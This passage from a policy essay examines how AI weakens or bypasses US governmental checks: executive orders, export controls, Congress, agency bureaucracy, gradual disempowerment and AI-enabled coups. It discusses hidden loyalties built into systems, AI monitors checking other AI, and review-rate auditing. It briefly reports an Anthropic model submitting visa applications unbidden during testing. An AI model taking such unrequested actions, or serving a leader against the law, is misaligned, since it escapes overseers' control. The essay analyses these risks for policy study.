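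People could still stop a measure without a formal veto point, because the president is free to take advice from anyone. The objections of a former adviser and some executives seem to have delayed the order by 12 days. Nobody had to publish the arguments that reached Trump before May 21, whereas people who object during a comment period have to put their arguments on the public record.

Speed was valuable in this case. If officials had started writing a rule in April 2026 and taken the 913 days calculated earlier, they would have finished in late 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced Mythos several times, and a threshold based on its abilities would be useless. Even the NRC's quick rule on tested reactors took 203 days from proposal to completion.

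The export-control directive shows what officials can miss when they skip consultation. A week of comments would probably have given Anthropic time to explain that it could not separate American users from foreign ones, and allied governments time to point out that their security teams were using the models to fix flaws. The department could have consulted them while delaying the release of details that might help an attacker. Instead, it eased the restrictions after two weeks and then abandoned them. Chatham House argues that such unpredictability discourages investment and weakens the cooperation that countries would need in an AI-related crisis.

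### Congress has not passed a frontier AI law

Congress had not passed a law setting safety requirements for frontier models by early December 2026. Its clearest contribution came in January, before Mythos appeared, when it provided up to $10 million to expand CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers the centre underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

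Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. The bill would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). They were still far from agreement, and Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

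Kupor argues that legislation would be a mistake because a rigid law could be obsolete almost immediately. This is a good objection to a statute that lists particular tests or sets a fixed capability score. But Congress can write the duty into law and let an agency update the details, as it did when it told the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" without defining the phrase. A similar AI law could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing and let the NSA revise the threshold each year. Companies could no longer opt out, and a president would need Congress's agreement to end the requirement.

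## Whether the limits will last

Most of the limits on changing these policies date from a time when only people could draft a rule, read the comments on it or carry out an order. Writers disagree about whether these limits will last as AI improves, and much of the disagreement is about what governments will still need people to do.

### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep the pace of AI adoption slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its largest effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products, each of which has its own speed limit. A developer can release a new model every few months, but an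 aviation regulator that wants to use one may have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because nobody can test a complex model in every situation where it will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether to grant bail or insurance. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

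Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage careless use of AI. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to only about 12 percent in 2024.

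The argument assumes institutions will want to keep their checks. A doctor who relies on a bad AI diagnosis can lose a lawsuit, but an official who signs a badly drafted pipeline rule seldom faces personal consequences. At the Transportation Department, the leaders wanted to move fast with Gemini, and the staff who objected could not overrule them.

The journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI will change the job market slowly. But he thinks its dangers are unusual, because new abilities can surprise even the developers, and that these dangers may justify "extraordinary" government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who don't have to reorganise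 a hospital or an agency before they use a model. They propose strengthening society's defences, for example by testing the software of schools and power grids and screening DNA orders. They argue that restricting models would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a restriction more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. About three weeks after they published their essay, the Commerce Department issued an export directive against Anthropic that did all three. Slow institutions may therefore limit how quickly agencies adopt AI without limiting how quickly a government reacts to it.

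*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself by doing AI research, though they expect outside obstacles to remain even then.

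Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended AI research. The researchers acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as the attack on HAWK. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction already looks doubtful, because in the British donation experiment the AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. But participants were giving up only part of a £1 bonus, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

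### Agencies that could do more

Nick Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, expects bureaucracy to survive artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and thinks it may even grow. He sees bureaucracy as how a large society takes in information, reasons about it, makes decisions and remembers them, and he argues that AI could improve each of these functions. A pipeline regulator might use AI to compare corrosion reports from across the country, or to find out why the agency rejected a similar proposal 30 years ago. Caputo also thinks AI could make an agency's reasoning easier for outsiders to examine.

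In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that more capable agencies would make better decisions. He argues that Caputo describes what agencies could produce but leaves out what their officials want. An agency's published reasons may not be the ones it acted on. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI will help them write more convincing justifications for decisions they have already made.

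Broughel also expects AI to damage the information that agencies receive. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it was a sign that the sender knew the subject and had a stake in the outcome. LLMs let anyone write one easily. He compares the result to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose an agency needs two hours to check each technical comment. If half the comments contain real evidence, it spends four hours for each useful one. If LLMs reduce the share to one in 50, it spends 100 hours. The agency may then start to skim every comment, which would give an engineer with real data less reason to write.

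Losing useful comments would matter because comments do change rules. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, surveyed 52 offices that write regulations, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes. But AI may also make comments easier to check. If software could confirm within a minute that a cited study exists and supports the claim, the engineer's comment would stand out again. The outcome depends on whether checking gets easier as quickly as writing does.

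In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. He suggests that AGI could help create those incentives if Congress, the courts and the public used it to examine agency decisions for themselves. Officials who expected a thorough check of their reasoning would have a stronger incentive to reason well.

The cancellation of the humanities grants offers evidence for both Broughel's view and Caputo's. ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cancellations that DOGE already wanted, as Broughel would predict. Those reasons helped the plaintiffs win, which is closer to Caputo's hope. But the plaintiffs saw them only because a judge ordered the government to hand over its files. Even a very capable AI auditor can examine only what an agency keeps, and the Transportation Department deletes most prompts after seven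 days. Caputo's proposal therefore depends at least as much on laws about records as on better AI.

### A state that needs fewer people

Better oversight would not help much if the government stopped caring what citizens thought. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a coup or any sudden advance in AI. Elections are the visible reason that states serve people, but they think a less visible one may matter more, which is that states need people to function. They give three examples:

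- Most governments depend on taxes from working citizens, so they have reason to educate them and keep them productive.
- Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks losing their support.
- People write, interpret and enforce the law, and can use their judgement when a rule would produce a cruel or absurd result.

If AI did most of the work in all three areas, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their people because they need less tax from them.

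This outcome could happen without any AI system wanting it, because governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states, save money and gain more predictable control over their own administration. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials might find the systems' decisions too complex to review without more AI. Eventually citizens might also need AI to understand the rules that apply to them.

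Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a strong state to protect people from the economic effects only moves the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them. They also doubt that people would stop the process once they noticed it, because companies and countries that held back would lose ground to competitors.

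Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that this account treats technology as the force that drives everything else. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one harm worsens another, but none in which harm provokes effective resistance. In past technological upheavals, people formed movements, fought over the new technology and changed its course. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly well before it is advanced enough to replace most officials, because people act on what they expect to happen.

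California's law against AI impersonation, which followed the disputed emails about gas heaters, is a small example of such resistance. But the law did little harm to any powerful group. Kulveit and colleagues worry about cases where resistance puts those who resist at a serious disadvantage, as when a country keeps human soldiers while its rival automates.

The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. By the same reasoning, if states stopped depending on their workers, established democracies might hold up better than new or weak ones. AI may also not always strengthen the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that a state could use AI to become despotic, or could lose its authority to private groups with powerful AI.

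So far, AI has rarely been the reason American agencies have fewer people. The Trump administration cut staff for political and budgetary reasons, and agencies then turned to AI to cover the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different cause, but the remaining staff still have less time to question what a model produces.

### Leaders who need fewer officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers how a few people could deliberately use AI to seize or abuse power. It starts from the fact that nobody can do this alone. A leader needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, and were loyal to the leader instead of the law, that check would disappear. The paper adds that a developer or official could build hidden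 loyalties into a system, and that a small group might gain exclusive access to the most capable models. The argument assumes that AI can replace the people whose refusal matters and will obey whoever controls it.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) applies this to ordinary government as well as to coups. Officials now sometimes refuse or delay clearly unlawful orders. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Having to work through a large bureaucracy also slows down leaders who stay within the law. The usual aim of AI safety, a model that reliably does what its user wants, does not protect against a user who abuses power.

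Some people would welcome a government without that friction. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, argues in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* that the idea follows easily from believing that a bureaucracy exists to carry out the leader's programme and that AGI is close. The humanities case is a modest example, although White House backing did more than the chatbot to let two outsiders overrule the agency's chairman.

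Gunitsky (2026) argues in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that automation appeals to autocrats because capable generals and ministers are useful but may plot against them. Rulers often appoint loyal mediocrities instead and govern badly as a result. AI could help them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them, but Gunitsky doubts it will be that easy. The ruler would still have to trust the engineers who train, maintain and update the system, and there would be fewer engineers than the subordinates they replaced, each with more power.

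In a democracy, AI companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Forethought considers companies poorly placed to do this because government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use their models. A refusal also helps only if no competitor will take the work.

### When there is more output than anyone can read

All of these writers expect people to keep approving important decisions, at least formally, but they disagree about whether the approval will mean anything. At one draft every 20 minutes, Gemini could write 120 in a 40-hour week. If an expert needs a week to check each draft properly, the Transportation Department would need 120 experts to keep up. No department wants 120 rules a week, but it could face the same shortage with five if only two experts remain.

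In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. A person would only have to check a sample of outputs, as a factory inspector checks a sample of boxes. This works for large numbers of similar decisions, where a sample shows how common errors are, but less well for safety rules, because each one is different and a single mistake can kill people. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and asks what is still "normal" about that.

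Agencies could have a second AI system check the first. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people are, because models write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other models can search. But the benefit depends on how different the two systems are. Suppose the first makes a serious error in one draft rule out of ten, and the second misses one error in ten. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the agency will issue about one rule in 100 with a serious error. If they share all their weaknesses, perhaps because both are versions of the same model, the figure could stay close to one in ten.

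An agency could record how often officials reject or substantially change a model's recommendations, which would give it some idea of whether they check the recommendations before approving them. A very low rate might mean that nobody is checking or that the model is excellent. To find out which, the agency would need to include some deliberately bad drafts without telling the officials.

### Who can remove a veto point

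AI can directly weaken limits that come from a shortage of time or expertise. It cannot repeal the Administrative Procedure Act, which would take a vote in Congress. But legal limits also depend on people respecting them. American courts have no force of their own to compel a president, so they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did the officials' work and followed only the president's instructions, they might keep applying a policy after a court struck it down. The strength of judicial review therefore depends partly on whom the systems obey, a question that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise.

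People in power have already weakened some limits without AI's help. The Senate majority set aside the parliamentarian's advice on California's emission rules, and the president removed a nuclear commissioner. Other limits were never strong. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive specifically governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Forethought suggests putting such rules into the defence and intelligence bills Congress must pass every year. It also favours requiring agencies to keep logs of their AI use as federal records, and training government AI to follow the law even when an official tells it not to.

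Removing some veto points might make people safer. Kapoor and Narayanan blame decades of veto points and procedure for the government's failure to strengthen its defences, and think the same problem makes emergency action by the president tempting. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. This complicates the case for slow institutions, but a reform that lets Congress fund better cyber defences in weeks might also let it abolish a safety rule just as fast. The risk is smaller if the reform removes duplicate reviews and keeps those in which someone independent can say no.

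### Whether AI systems have policy aims of their own

An AI system would have a policy aim of its own if it worked towards a particular law or rule that nobody had asked for. Most of the arguments above do not require AI to have such an aim. Kulveit and colleagues describe harm from competition between people and institutions, and the fear about coups is that AI will be too obedient. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which organise what people know and do. *AI in Government*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, attributes the problem with DOGE to "the aims of the people behind" the machines.

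The cases from 2025 and 2026 contain no direct evidence that an AI system pursued its own policy aim. The closest case is the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. That action was unwanted, but nothing public suggests that the model was trying to change visa policy. ChatGPT's odd answers about humanities grants are easier to explain as an attempt to give its user what he seemed to want.

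Such an aim would also have been hard to detect in these cases. Nobody outside the agencies has seen most of the prompts and drafts, and a model could favour one policy through its choice of studies without stating a preference. A better test would give a model the same proposed reactor rule several times, with instructions to argue for stricter limits, looser limits or neither. If the drafts repeatedly favoured the same policy despite the instructions, that would show a persistent preference, though not where it came from.

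In the DOCKET test, most models' comments leaned towards the views of government and industry. The models' training texts probably explain this better than any wish to influence policy. But the bias could spread further than a human official's, which affects one office, because dozens of agencies may use the same model. If they all let it summarise comments or write first drafts, the same arguments could be left out of rules on pipelines, reactors and aircraft, and each agency would see only its own small part of the pattern.
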